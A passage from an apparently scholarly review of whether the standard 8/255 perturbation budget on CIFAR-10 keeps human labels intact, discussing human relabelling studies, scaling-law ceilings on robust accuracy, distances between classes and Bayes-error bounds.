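A more recent paper on fooling large vision-language models, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), reports even lower rates. In its study, people sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed, into "perturbed" and "clean".

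| | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Are these two images the same? | 11% | 39% | not tested |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Is this image perturbed? | over half | over 80% | not tested |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Is this image perturbed? | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

At 8/255, the share of perturbed images that people caught ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this range. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants an example perturbed at 8/255, so people knew what to look for. Each bird also appeared in five versions, which gave people several chances to compare. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants had one second per image and had to rely on memory.

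How noticeable a perturbation is also depends on the attack. In a second test in the 2026 paper, ten people each picked the 20 most perturbed-looking images out of 40, all from attacks at 16/255. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one unprompted.

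These rates can't be applied directly to CIFAR-10, because its images are much smaller and the difference in size could push the rate either way. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image turns every pixel into a visible block, which makes a stray colour easier to spot. But the unperturbed image already looks coarse, so a viewer who has not seen it has less reason to suspect the extra grain. The weaker finding that many perturbations of 8/255 are visible to people who look for them should still hold for CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with Addepalli and colleagues' treatment of changes up to 12/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible.

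Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that robustness to smaller ones matters more. This makes sense where a person checks the images, but they didn't ask participants what the images show, so their study can't tell us whether the labels are still right. Other crowd studies don't test this either. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, participants rate how heavily someone has modified an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone had people guess which label a machine had given, and found in eight experiments that they picked the machine's label over the alternatives. This doesn't show that people saw what the label describes, since a person can guess that a machine would call a pattern of noise an armadillo without seeing one.

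### Why noticing and mislabelling come apart

People can notice a perturbation and still recognise the object because the eye averages out speckle. Suppose an attack moves every pixel in a 4 by 4 block up or down by 8 steps, with random signs. Each pixel visibly changes, but the block's average brightness typically shifts by only about 2 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues give the adversarial patch as a cruder example of a visible change that leaves the correct label intact. The patch is a conspicuous, sticker-like area that fools a model while the rest of the picture is unchanged.

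If all 16 pixels in the block move the same way, the block's brightness shifts by the full 8 steps. There is no speckle to reveal the change, and a shift that follows an object's edge can redraw that edge. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a deer's antlers may be a few faint pixels against trees. If an attacker fades them into the trees, the animal could pass for a horse, and the picture would show no sign of tampering. The hand-edited digits are similar, because the edits replaced one plausible digit with another.

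How researchers measured noticing therefore determines whether a low rate is reassuring. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people both the original and the perturbed image. If viewers cannot tell a perturbed ship from the original, they have no basis for labeling the two differently, so a low rate is good evidence that the label has survived. Redgrave and Czajka showed one image at a time and asked whether it was perturbed. A ship that had turned into a convincing airplane could pass that test, because viewers who do not know it was a ship would see only an ordinary airplane.

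## Relabelling the images that defeat a leading model at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues asked people what CIFAR-10 images show when perturbed at 8/255, the standard benchmark's budget. They used the test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their own model. If people also reject the original label of such an image, the label may be at fault.

The model is a convolutional network with 366 million parameters. It was trained mostly on 300 million distinct synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10, because earlier work had shown that extra synthetic images raise robust accuracy. It classifies 93.68% of unperturbed test images correctly, and its robust accuracy is 73.71%.

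That is still the best score on the RobustBench leaderboard for this budget, so the images in the relabelling study are the ones that defeat the current leader. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives only the higher figure. It counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard at 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024.

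### How the raters worked

The model's robust accuracy was 73.71%, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all of these, working at home or in the office in batches of 100 over several days. For each image, a web page first showed the perturbed version, and the rater chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or higher. The page then showed the clean version (the original photograph), which the rater labelled in the same way. After each pair, raters could see how often they had been right and how often they had given the same answer as the model.

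The fourth rater was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe images. It labelled only the perturbed versions. The researchers gave it instructions with the ten classes and asked for a confidence rating, but did not mention an attack. In a trial on some of the images, a warning that an attack might have altered the objects improved its performance by about 5%. They left the warning out because it made the instructions much more complicated and the human raters had not received the same details.

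The model misclassified about a quarter of the 2,629 images without any attack. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.68%, so it got 632 test images wrong before any perturbation, and these also count as failures in robust accuracy. There is no need to perturb an image that the model already gets wrong, so some or all of the 632 may have reached the raters unaltered. Bartoldson and colleagues do not say whether they did. If all of them did, the perturbations can have harmed only the other 1,997.

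### Valid, deceptive and ambiguous images

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original class, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. They rejected the simpler rule of accepting any image for which at least one rater gave the original class, because raters with little confidence were often right, and some of their answers must have been lucky guesses. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 were valid and 727 (28%) were invalid. The invalid images make up 7.3% of the whole test set.

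An invalid image counted as deceptive if the model and a majority of the people gave it the same wrong class. About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive. The remaining 443 or so were ambiguous, with no clearly visible object.

The main example of a deceptive image is a horse that both the network and people took for a dog. In others, a cat became a bird, a bird became a deer and a deer became a dog. The clean photographs show their subjects much more clearly, and the perturbed versions have features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lack. The ambiguous images look warped or show an object that is hard to make out. The researchers say the attack produces these effects by altering edges, textures and colours. One rater said it sometimes blurred part of the object into the background.

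The assumption has to hold for every image, so it is false at 8/255 if the raters are right about a label change in even one of the 284 deceptive images. The number of invalid images is much less certain, partly because it depends on the rule for counting them.

The rule is much better at rejecting images in which the object has vanished than images that sit halfway between two classes. Suppose a picture labelled "horse" looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four raters picks one of the two at random, with low confidence. At least two of them will say "horse" 11 times out of 16, and the picture will then count as valid even though "horse" is not the clear best answer. If the picture showed no trace of any object and the raters guessed evenly among ten classes, it would count as valid only about 5% of the time.

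Including GPT-4 also lowers the number of invalid images, because a correct answer from it can help an image reach the two votes it needs to count as valid, and a wrong answer never cancels a person's correct one. GPT-4 named the original class for 1,160 of the 2,629 images, or 44%.

The threshold for deception, on the other hand, is low. Two of three raters are enough, and that 67% agreement is just below the 70% that Tramèr and colleagues required for their digits. To meet their standard, all three raters would have to agree, so some of the 284 images would probably drop out of the deceptive group, though they could still be invalid.

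The rule also does not use the clean versions. A photograph of a distant bird may be unreadable before any attack and still count as one of the 727, so the perturbation cannot be blamed for all of them.

Lee and colleagues saw no label changes among their five images at this budget, which is unsurprising if 2.8% of test images are deceptive.

### What the 90.46% figure measures

Bartoldson and colleagues report an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the perturbed test set. Nobody labelled the whole test set, though. The figure rests on the assumption that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right. The rest is arithmetic:

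0.9046 × 10,000 = 9,046 correct answers

9,046 − 7,371 = 1,675 correct answers on the images that people did label

1,675 / 2,629 = 63.7%

The average person therefore gave the original class for about 64% of the perturbed images and another class for the remaining 954. These are the "roughly 10%" of the test set that people misclassify by this estimate.

People also misread clean CIFAR-10 images, so the attack did not cause all of those errors. The labels for the clean versions make it possible to subtract the errors it did not cause. Bartoldson and colleagues write that average accuracy was "25% lower" on the perturbed images, which could mean a drop of 25 percentage points or a drop of a quarter of the clean accuracy.

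| | Drop of 25 percentage points | Drop of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the clean versions | 89% | 85% |
| Images misread when clean | 297 | 396 |
| Further images misread when perturbed | 657 | 558 |
| Further images as a share of the test set | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The researchers probably mean percentage points, because elsewhere they describe an improvement in robust accuracy from about 71% to 74% as a gain of 3%, which is right only in points. If so, the perturbations cause the average person to misread about 660 images, or 6.6% of the test set, in addition to about 300 that the person would have misread without any attack. Under the alternative reading, the loss is smaller by only one percentage point of the test set.

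The clean images were not typical of the test set, since a strong model had misclassified about a quarter of them without any perturbation. This may help explain why people who knew the dataset well had an error rate of 11% on them. In the crowd study by Sharif and colleagues, members of the public disagreed with the official label for 9% of randomly chosen clean images.

The counts of 660 images and 727 invalid images are close, but they are different measurements. The 660 is an average over three people, corrected for clean errors, while the 727 combines the answers of four raters without that correction.

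Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, and they also give an average human score without them. Together, the two averages imply that people named the original class in about 83% of the valid images and 14% of the invalid ones. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The 14% is limited evidence that the invalid images no longer show their original class, because the rule selected them for having few correct answers. The 83% is more informative because it shows that valid images were not always easy to recognise. On average, each person got about 330 of them wrong.

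### The scaling law and its ceiling

The same researchers reached a limit near 90% by a route that involves no human raters. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted an equation, called a scaling law, to the results. It predicts how a model's loss falls as the network and the dataset grow. For synthetic training images as good as real ones, it is:

L(N, D) = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

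Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow, but the 0.48 is constant. It is the fitted estimate of the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect data.

To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to models for which they knew both:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

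For a network with 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect training images, the loss is 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.68, which the line converts to an accuracy of about 74%. Ten times as many parameters and images would require about a hundred times as much computation, lowering the loss to 0.60 and raising the accuracy to 81%. At the loss floor of 0.48, the accuracy would be 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898, or 89.8%.

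The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 roughly 3,000 years.

The ceiling of 89.8% is very close to the human figure of 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid images explain why models cannot do better. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where they work, also says the human study supports the scaling law. The match would be impressive support if the two numbers independently measured the same thing, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

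The ceiling depends on which equation is used. A more complicated version, which the researchers fitted to all of their datasets, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same line converts 0.52 to an accuracy of 86.8%. The accuracies also come from a 40-step PGD attack, and models tend to score about one percentage point lower against AutoAttack. The equivalent ceiling for the benchmark is therefore nearer 89% with the simpler equation and 86% with the more complicated one.

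Extrapolating along a straight line is a bigger problem. The line fits the observed models very well (R² = 0.98), but the best model in the study had an accuracy of only about 74%, so reaching 90% means extending the line by another 16 points. Nobody knows whether it stays straight that far, and it has to bend eventually, because at a loss of zero it would give an accuracy of 126%.

There is also a possible source for the floor that has nothing to do with invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their networks with label smoothing, a common technique that discourages overconfidence. In its usual form, at the strength they used, the target for a picture of a horse is 91% horse and 1% for each of the other nine classes. A model that reproduced this target exactly would still have a loss of

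−0.91 × ln(0.91) − 9 × 0.01 × ln(0.01) = 0.50

even though it classified every image correctly. That is almost the same as the fitted floor. The researchers describe the loss in their equation only as the TRADES loss, which adds the error on clean images to a penalty for changing the answer when the image is perturbed. If it includes the smoothing, a floor near 0.50 is what one would expect from perfect models. If it doesn't, the floor needs another explanation, and invalid images are a reasonable candidate.

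About 300 of the 954 human errors occurred on photographs that people also misread when clean. Those errors need not limit a model, since the best standard classifiers label 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to the records Bunzel collected. Without those errors, human accuracy rises to about 93.4%, which matches the ceiling less closely.

Invalid images make a perfect score undesirable, but they don't set a strict limit on a model's score either. Bartoldson and colleagues write that networks would fail on such images by definition, except by chance. But the benchmark rewards the original label, and a perturbed image may contain traces of the original that a network can use and a person can't see. If the original label is "horse", a network that answers "horse" gets the point even if people see a dog.

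The scaling law and the human study also concern different perturbations. The raters saw images designed to defeat a model with 73.71% robust accuracy, while the ceiling applies to a hypothetical model that is far more robust. An attack on that model would have to find other perturbations, and people might misread more or fewer of them. The match shows that the two results are compatible, but it adds little to the evidence the raters' answers provide about labels at 8/255.

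### Which way the limits of the study push the estimate

Only three people rated the images, but the overall result does not depend on one careless rater, because accuracy fell by at least 21% for each of them and by 25% on average. A larger panel would mainly help with individual images. If two raters see a dog and one sees a horse, three answers are too few to establish what people in general would say.

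A more serious problem is that all three labellers belonged to the team, which could bias the estimate in either direction. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which should have made them better than outsiders at recognizing a blurry deer. They also knew that the images had fooled a network, and someone who sees a dog in such a picture may suspect that it was originally something else and answer "horse". Both effects reduce the number of invalid images. But labelling 5,258 images is tiring, and researchers who expect a limit near 90% have less reason to struggle with a difficult picture, both of which increase the number.

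The running scores probably helped the raters too. After a few hundred pairs, each followed by the clean version, a rater could learn how the attack typically turns horses into dogs and correct for it. Someone seeing one of these images for the first time would lack that practice, which is another reason to think the study undercounts the images that outsiders would judge invalid.

Raters always saw the perturbed version of an image before the clean one, so they could not label the perturbed version from memory of the original. But having already studied the perturbed version may have made the clean one easier to recognize. That would raise clean accuracy and widen the gap between the two versions, so the 6.6% loss may be an overestimate. The order could also have the opposite effect if raters stuck to their first answer, but the clean image should be clear enough to prevent this in most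 cases. Neither effect would change the count of 727, which does not depend on the clean labels.

One could avoid the problem by having different people label the two versions, as Sharif and colleagues did.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes human errors look rarer than they are. People surely misread some of those images, perturbed or not. If they misread 2%, the 147 additional errors would lower human accuracy from 90.46% to about 89%. Some of the misread images could be what Tramèr and colleagues call invariance adversarial examples, in which the perturbation changes people's answer but not the model's. The study could not find any of these because it included only images the model had misclassified.

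AutoAttack also does not try to mislead people, so its perturbations probably mislead them much less than the worst ones the budget permits. Sharif and colleagues showed how much perturbations designed to mislead people can add to their errors at 25.5/255, but nobody has published the same comparison for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The study's figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how many test images have some perturbation within the budget that changes or erases their class.

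The 7.3% estimate should not be applied to every model on the leaderboard, because a perturbation's effect on people depends on the model it was made to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the most robust model available. A weaker model fails on many more images, but often because of changes that mean nothing to a person, so the estimate could be too high for AutoAttack images made from other models.

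### Evidence from other models and raters

No replication with a large panel of outside raters seems to have appeared by October 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to encourage one by putting some of their images online in the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*. Visitors label 25 images, each first perturbed and then clean, and the site records their scores. The quiz could collect answers from many more people than the original study, but it is poorly suited to correcting the estimate. The set of images is small, and visitors choose whether to take part. They also read in the introduction that perturbations like these trick people, and they see the correct label after each pair.

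*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) provides independent support. Fort had helped develop a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a single network, and other researchers reported that they had reduced its robust accuracy almost to zero. He found a mistake in their code. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255 but did not limit the total change. After two rounds a colour value could be almost 16/255 from the original, and by the end the change could reach 160/255.

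The attack's developers confirmed the mistake. An error of this kind could make label changes that need a much larger budget appear to occur at 8/255. Fort then ran attacks that stayed within 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with images of the same size but 100 classes. His preliminary measurements put the defence's robust accuracy above 20%. In the attacks that succeeded, he found that the perturbations quite often affected people the same way they affected the model.

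He showed two of the images to the audience at a lecture in November 2024 and gave them a short list of classes. They overwhelmingly called a perturbed picture of a house a road, and they called a perturbed picture of the sea a mountain. The model had made the same mistakes.

Unlike the raters in the larger study, the audience had not worked on the defence, and the model was a different kind. But two images chosen by the speaker cannot show how often labels change. The short list may also have steered the audience towards the wrong class, and people answering together in a lecture hall can influence one another. The demonstration makes it less likely that label changes at 8/255 are limited to one network or one research team, but it does not help assess the 7.3% figure.

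*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a similar observation about CIFAR-10, but without human raters. The paper compares, by eye, images made by attacking a standard and an adversarially trained version of the same network. Fooling the robust version seemed to require more meaningful changes. In pictures of boats that it misclassified as cars, for example, the perturbation had added shapes that looked like wheels. The paper measures perturbations by Euclidean length, so its pictures do not test the 8/255 budget. But they show an attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model adding parts of another class, as in the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

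## The distance between classes as evidence that labels are safe

People have labelled only a few thousand perturbed CIFAR-10 images, most of which had already fooled a classifier. The best argument from measurement for the 8/255 budget uses the distance between classes, which can be computed for the whole dataset without human raters. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this distance to find out whether a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. It would have to if images of different classes were so close that their ε-balls overlapped, because an image in the overlap would need two labels.

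### The closest pair

Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each of the 50,000 training images to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 of the colour range, or 54/255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220, or 56/255.

The minimum distance between classes depends on a single pair of images, so one wrong label can make it much too small. In SVHN, the house-number dataset, one picture appears twice in the training set, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, so the minimum is zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and a third image that was clearly mislabelled, and the minimum rose to 0.094. They also removed a few images from a subset of ImageNet, including three that appeared both as a cat and as a dog. They mention no removals for CIFAR-10. Some of its labels may still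 be wrong, because a mislabelled image lowers the minimum only if it is very close to an image with a different label.

Two balls of radius ε share an image only if their centres are at most 2ε apart. With the closest pair 54 steps apart, this gives:

| Budget | Twice the budget | Balls around the closest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16 steps | 38 steps apart |
| 16/255 | 32 steps | 22 steps apart |
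| 25.5/255 | 51 steps | 3 steps apart |
| 32/255 | 64 steps | overlap |

At 32/255, the image halfway between the two photographs is within both balls, since its colour values are all within 27 steps of those in each photograph. A classifier can give the halfway image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the pair. If one photograph shows a ship and the other an airplane, the halfway image cannot clearly show both to people either. As long as people agree with the labels of the two photographs, a change of at most 27 steps has made at least one of those labels wrong. The stricter form of the assumption, O(x + Δ) = O(x) for every perturbation, is therefore false at 32/255.

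The proof concerns only one pair of images, though. On average, a training image is 0.479 (about 122/255) from its nearest neighbour with another label, so overlaps at 32/255 may be rare. An overlap that involves a training image also does not lower a model's benchmark score, because the benchmark scores only test images.

### How separation permits a perfect classifier

Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that r-separated classes always allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to perturbations of size r. The classifier gives each class i a score:

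f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

Here X_i is the set of all images of class i, and dist is the distance from x to the nearest of them. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. A photograph of a ship has a score of 0 for ship and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image by a distance d changes each score by at most d/r. A function whose rate of change is bounded like this is called Lipschitz. A perturbation of size r can therefore raise the ship score to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so no other class can score lower than ship.

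Suppose the closest pair is a ship and an airplane 54 steps apart. After a perturbation of 8 steps, the ship image is at most 8 steps from the original and at least 46 from the airplane. At 16 steps, these bounds are 16 and 38. At 32 steps, the image may be 32 steps from the original and only 22 from the airplane, so the guarantee fails.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) turns this idea into a two-layer network whose units measure L∞ distances. For any r-separated dataset, one can construct such a network with 100% certified robust accuracy, meaning it provably keeps the right label throughout every ball.

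Yang and colleagues also showed that an ordinary network can do nearly as well if it trains on the test images. Their network classified all of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 99.99% of them under attack at 0.031, just below 8/255. The same training method without the test images reached 84% on unperturbed test images and 42% under attack. Standard adversarial training showed a similar gap, with about 93% accuracy under attack on training images and 44% on test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods that generalise poorly and is not inherent in the task.

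The distance between classes is a good answer to the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy and robustness conflict. In that problem, the classes overlap, and the attacker's shift of 0.06 is as large as the distance between the two class averages. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 is only 15% of the distance between the closest two images from different classes.

The theorem requires the complete set of images in each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises a related problem it calls misalignment, in which a photograph can be far from every other class and even farther from its own. For example, a new picture of a ship might be 90 steps from the nearest airplane and 110 from the nearest ship. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest stored photograph would call it an airplane even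 without a perturbation.

The distance between classes is also a poor guide to choosing a perturbation budget for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a budget less than a fifth of the value the theory suggests.

### Why disjoint balls do not protect the label

If the balls around images of different classes do not overlap, no image is assigned two different labels, but the label it is assigned may still be wrong. The ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph of a ship contains no training photograph of an airplane, yet people might see an airplane in some of the vast number of other images it contains.

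Finding an airplane 54 steps from a ship shows that people's answer changes within 54 steps, or ε*(x) ≤ 54/255 in the earlier notation. Showing that a budget is safe requires a lower bound on ε*(x), a distance within which the answer never changes. Distances between photographs can prove that a budget is too large, as they do for 32/255, but they cannot provide this lower bound.

The crowd study by Sharif and colleagues is a counterexample. At their budget of 0.1, people's accuracy fell to 36% on images steered to look different. Yet balls of that size around the closest pair of images from different classes are still 3 steps apart, so by the separation argument this budget would be safe too.

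Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give a more general reason not to assume that nearby images share the original image's label. Seven changes of at most 8 steps each can turn the ship into the airplane. If no such change ever altered what an image shows, the ship and the airplane would have the same label, and by the same reasoning so would all images. At least one of the seven changes must therefore alter people's answer, even if only from "ship" to "no clear object". The budget is safe only if every photograph in the dataset is more than 8 steps from any image that people would label differently.

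*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) shows that, among all possible images of a given large size, almost every member of a class is very close to an image outside it, compared with the typical distance between two random images. This holds however the images are divided into classes. Nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, so the result is weak evidence about photographs. But it does mean that photographs can be far apart even when most possible images lie close to a class boundary.

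### The same test with random labels

L∞ distances between photographs are large because they measure only the largest difference among 3,072 colour values, which has little to do with what the photographs show. If a single value differs by 54 steps, the two images are at least 54 steps apart. Shifting a photograph of a ship sideways by one pixel can cause a difference that large where the dark hull meets a bright sky.

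An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows this, although they drew a different conclusion from it. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances between classes again.

| | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Closest pair, training images | 54 steps | 32 steps |
| Closest pair, test image and training image | 56 steps | 25 steps |
| Average distance to nearest training image with another label, from training images | 122 steps | 121 steps |

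They point out that the real classes are better separated than the random ones. This is true of the minimum distance, because some images of the same class are unusually close together and random labels put some of these pairs in different classes. But the average distance hardly changes, and even with random labels the minimum is 25/255, more than the 16/255 needed to keep balls of radius 8/255 from overlapping.

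So at 8/255, the dataset passes the separation test even when its labels are random. The theorem implies that a perfectly robust classifier would exist for those labels too, even where a ship is labelled "frog". Passing the test therefore cannot be evidence that people would agree with a label, whether at the centre of a ball or elsewhere in it. The test is slightly more demanding at 16/255, where the randomly labelled images fail it.

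The same reasoning applies to the network that reached 99.99% after training on the test images. To score that well, it must assign the original label to almost every perturbed image that attacks have tried. A network with perfect robust accuracy would even assign the label "horse" to the perturbed horse that people took for a dog in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

### Whether overlapping classes limit robust accuracy

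Yang and colleagues treat each photograph as having one certain label. Another line of research treats the classes as probability distributions, which can overlap. If an image with a given set of colour values is a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. Its average error over all images is called the Bayes error:

β = E[ 1 − max over k of p(k | x) ]

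Perturbations of up to ε can make errors unavoidable if classes come within 2ε of each other, even if they do not overlap. For problems with two classes, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) proves that the lowest possible error equals the smallest share of the probability that one must remove to leave the classes 2ε apart. None of the CIFAR-10 photographs that Yang and colleagues measured would have to be removed at ε = 8/255 or 16/255.

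Other estimates based directly on the photographs agree. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the minimum error for any classifier from how well an attacker could match images of one class with images of another. For CIFAR-10, this minimum stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, twice the budget in the crowd study, so the method misses what the separation test misses. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes later extensions to many classes, which measure the overlap between the regions where each class is concentrated.

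Zhang and Sun, by contrast, calculated that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 2/255. The best certified result they cite, from 2023, was 62.84%. If they are right, overlap between classes already rules out certified accuracy on about a third of images at a quarter of the usual 8/255 budget.

To estimate the overlap, they first used kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each image and adds up the clouds for each class. They then averaged each class's density over the ε-ball (a convolution), which spreads every image's label over its neighbours. They prove that this can never reduce the Bayes error. Finally, they counted as errors all the probability too close to a class boundary, plus the remaining uncertainty elsewhere.

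The approach works well on Moons, an artificial dataset with two classes and only two values per example, where the densities have an exact formula. The calculated limit was 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. CIFAR-10 has no such formula, so one has to estimate a density over 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand images per class, and the chosen width of the clouds can determine whether the classes overlap. Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error is zero unless identical inputs have different labels. No two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are identical, so the overlap must come from the clouds rather than the photographs.

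A benchmark result also makes the limit of 67.49% hard to believe. The model of Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so for the limit to hold, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples within 2/255 on at least 6% of the test images. That is possible, since attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it seems unlikely.

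*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) puts the limit much higher. It assumes a classifier that gets a fixed share of images wrong, and estimates the smallest share of other images that must lie within 8/255 of those mistakes. By this estimate, the best possible classifier could have an error of only 6.3% under attack, although nobody knows whether a network could learn it. One method therefore allows more than 93% accuracy under attack at 8/255 while another allows 67% at 2/255, so these calculations offer little support for the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from scaling laws.

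Zhang and Sun answer Yang and colleagues by arguing that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information, so some labels must be uncertain however far apart the images are. They cite CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels from many people, in which over a third of the images received more than one label. This is a fair criticism of treating every label as certain, but some of the disagreement may come from careless raters. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) found that a Bayes error estimated directly from the CIFAR-10H labels was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a common image classifier. No classifier can beat the true Bayes error on average, so the estimate must be too high.

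The calculated limit also depends heavily on requiring the right answer everywhere in the ball. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun let a classifier give a different answer on up to 10% of the ball around each image. The limit for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose by more than 27%, close to the limit for unperturbed images. Their formula shows why. An optimal classifier that meets the relaxed requirement is guaranteed to keep its answer only within a smaller ball, of size

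ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where κ is the share of exceptions allowed and n is the number of colour values. With κ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, a budget of 2 steps shrinks to about a thousandth of a step. A classifier can therefore answer correctly on 90% of a ball while an image that it gets wrong lies almost at the centre.

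## Why looking at images cannot certify a dataset

Lee and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out label changes or ambiguous images within the perturbation budget, because they could not inspect every image in every dataset. They were right not to claim that their five pictures showed 8/255 to be safe, and inspecting more images would have solved only part of the problem.

A single clear label change would disprove the assumption, but an unchanged label shows only that one perturbation of one photograph was harmless, at least to the people who looked. Concluding that a budget is safe requires generalising from the sample to the dataset, from one perturbed version of each photograph to every image in its ball, and from a few raters' answers to the oracle label.

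### From a sample to the dataset

Suppose an attack changes the class of a share r of the images in a dataset, and a researcher inspects n of them at random. The chance of seeing no changed image is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share of changed images were above the upper bound, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no changed images. For samples of more than about 30 images, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of images in the sample.

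| Images inspected, none changed | Upper bound on the share changed | The same share of 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,507 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The formula treats every draw as independent. A researcher who never inspects the same image twice needs about 2,600 images instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten changed images in the test set. If only one image has changed, the chance of catching it is the share of the set inspected, so a 95% chance requires inspecting 9,500 images in the test set or 47,500 in the training set.

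A small sample can miss the deceptive images entirely. If 2.8% of the perturbed test images are deceptive, as Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255, a random sample of five will contain none of them 87% of the time, and a random sample of 100 will contain none about 6% of the time.

The bound also requires a random sample. Someone trying to disprove the assumption would do better to start with low-contrast photographs, because Addepalli and colleagues found that these changed class most easily. But finding no label changes in a hand-picked sample gives no upper bound on label changes in the rest of the dataset.

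### From one perturbed image to the whole ball

A researcher who inspected all 10,000 perturbed test images would have no sampling error, but would have seen only one possible perturbed version of each original. Each original has up to about 10^3780 such versions at 8/255, 10^4665 at 16/255 and 10^5569 at 32/255.

One could also take a random sample from a ball, but that would only estimate what fraction of its images show something else, and the assumption is that none do. If 3,000 random perturbations of a photograph left its label unchanged, at most 0.1% of the ball would probably show something else. That could still be 10 to the power 3,777 images.

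Random sampling is also very unlikely to find perturbations that change what an image shows. Darkening a patch of 4 by 4 pixels requires lowering all 48 of its colour values together. If each value instead moves up or down by 8 steps at random, all 48 go down about once in 280 trillion attempts. Most perturbations in the ball therefore look like faint noise, but an attacker who wants to fade a bird's wing into the sky can choose the necessary changes directly.

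PGD and AutoAttack search the ball much more efficiently than random sampling, but they look for images that fool a network. Whether they also find images that would change people's answers is partly luck. Tramèr and colleagues tested how much the search method matters on MNIST's handwritten digits. They built perturbations without using any classifier, aiming to change what people see.

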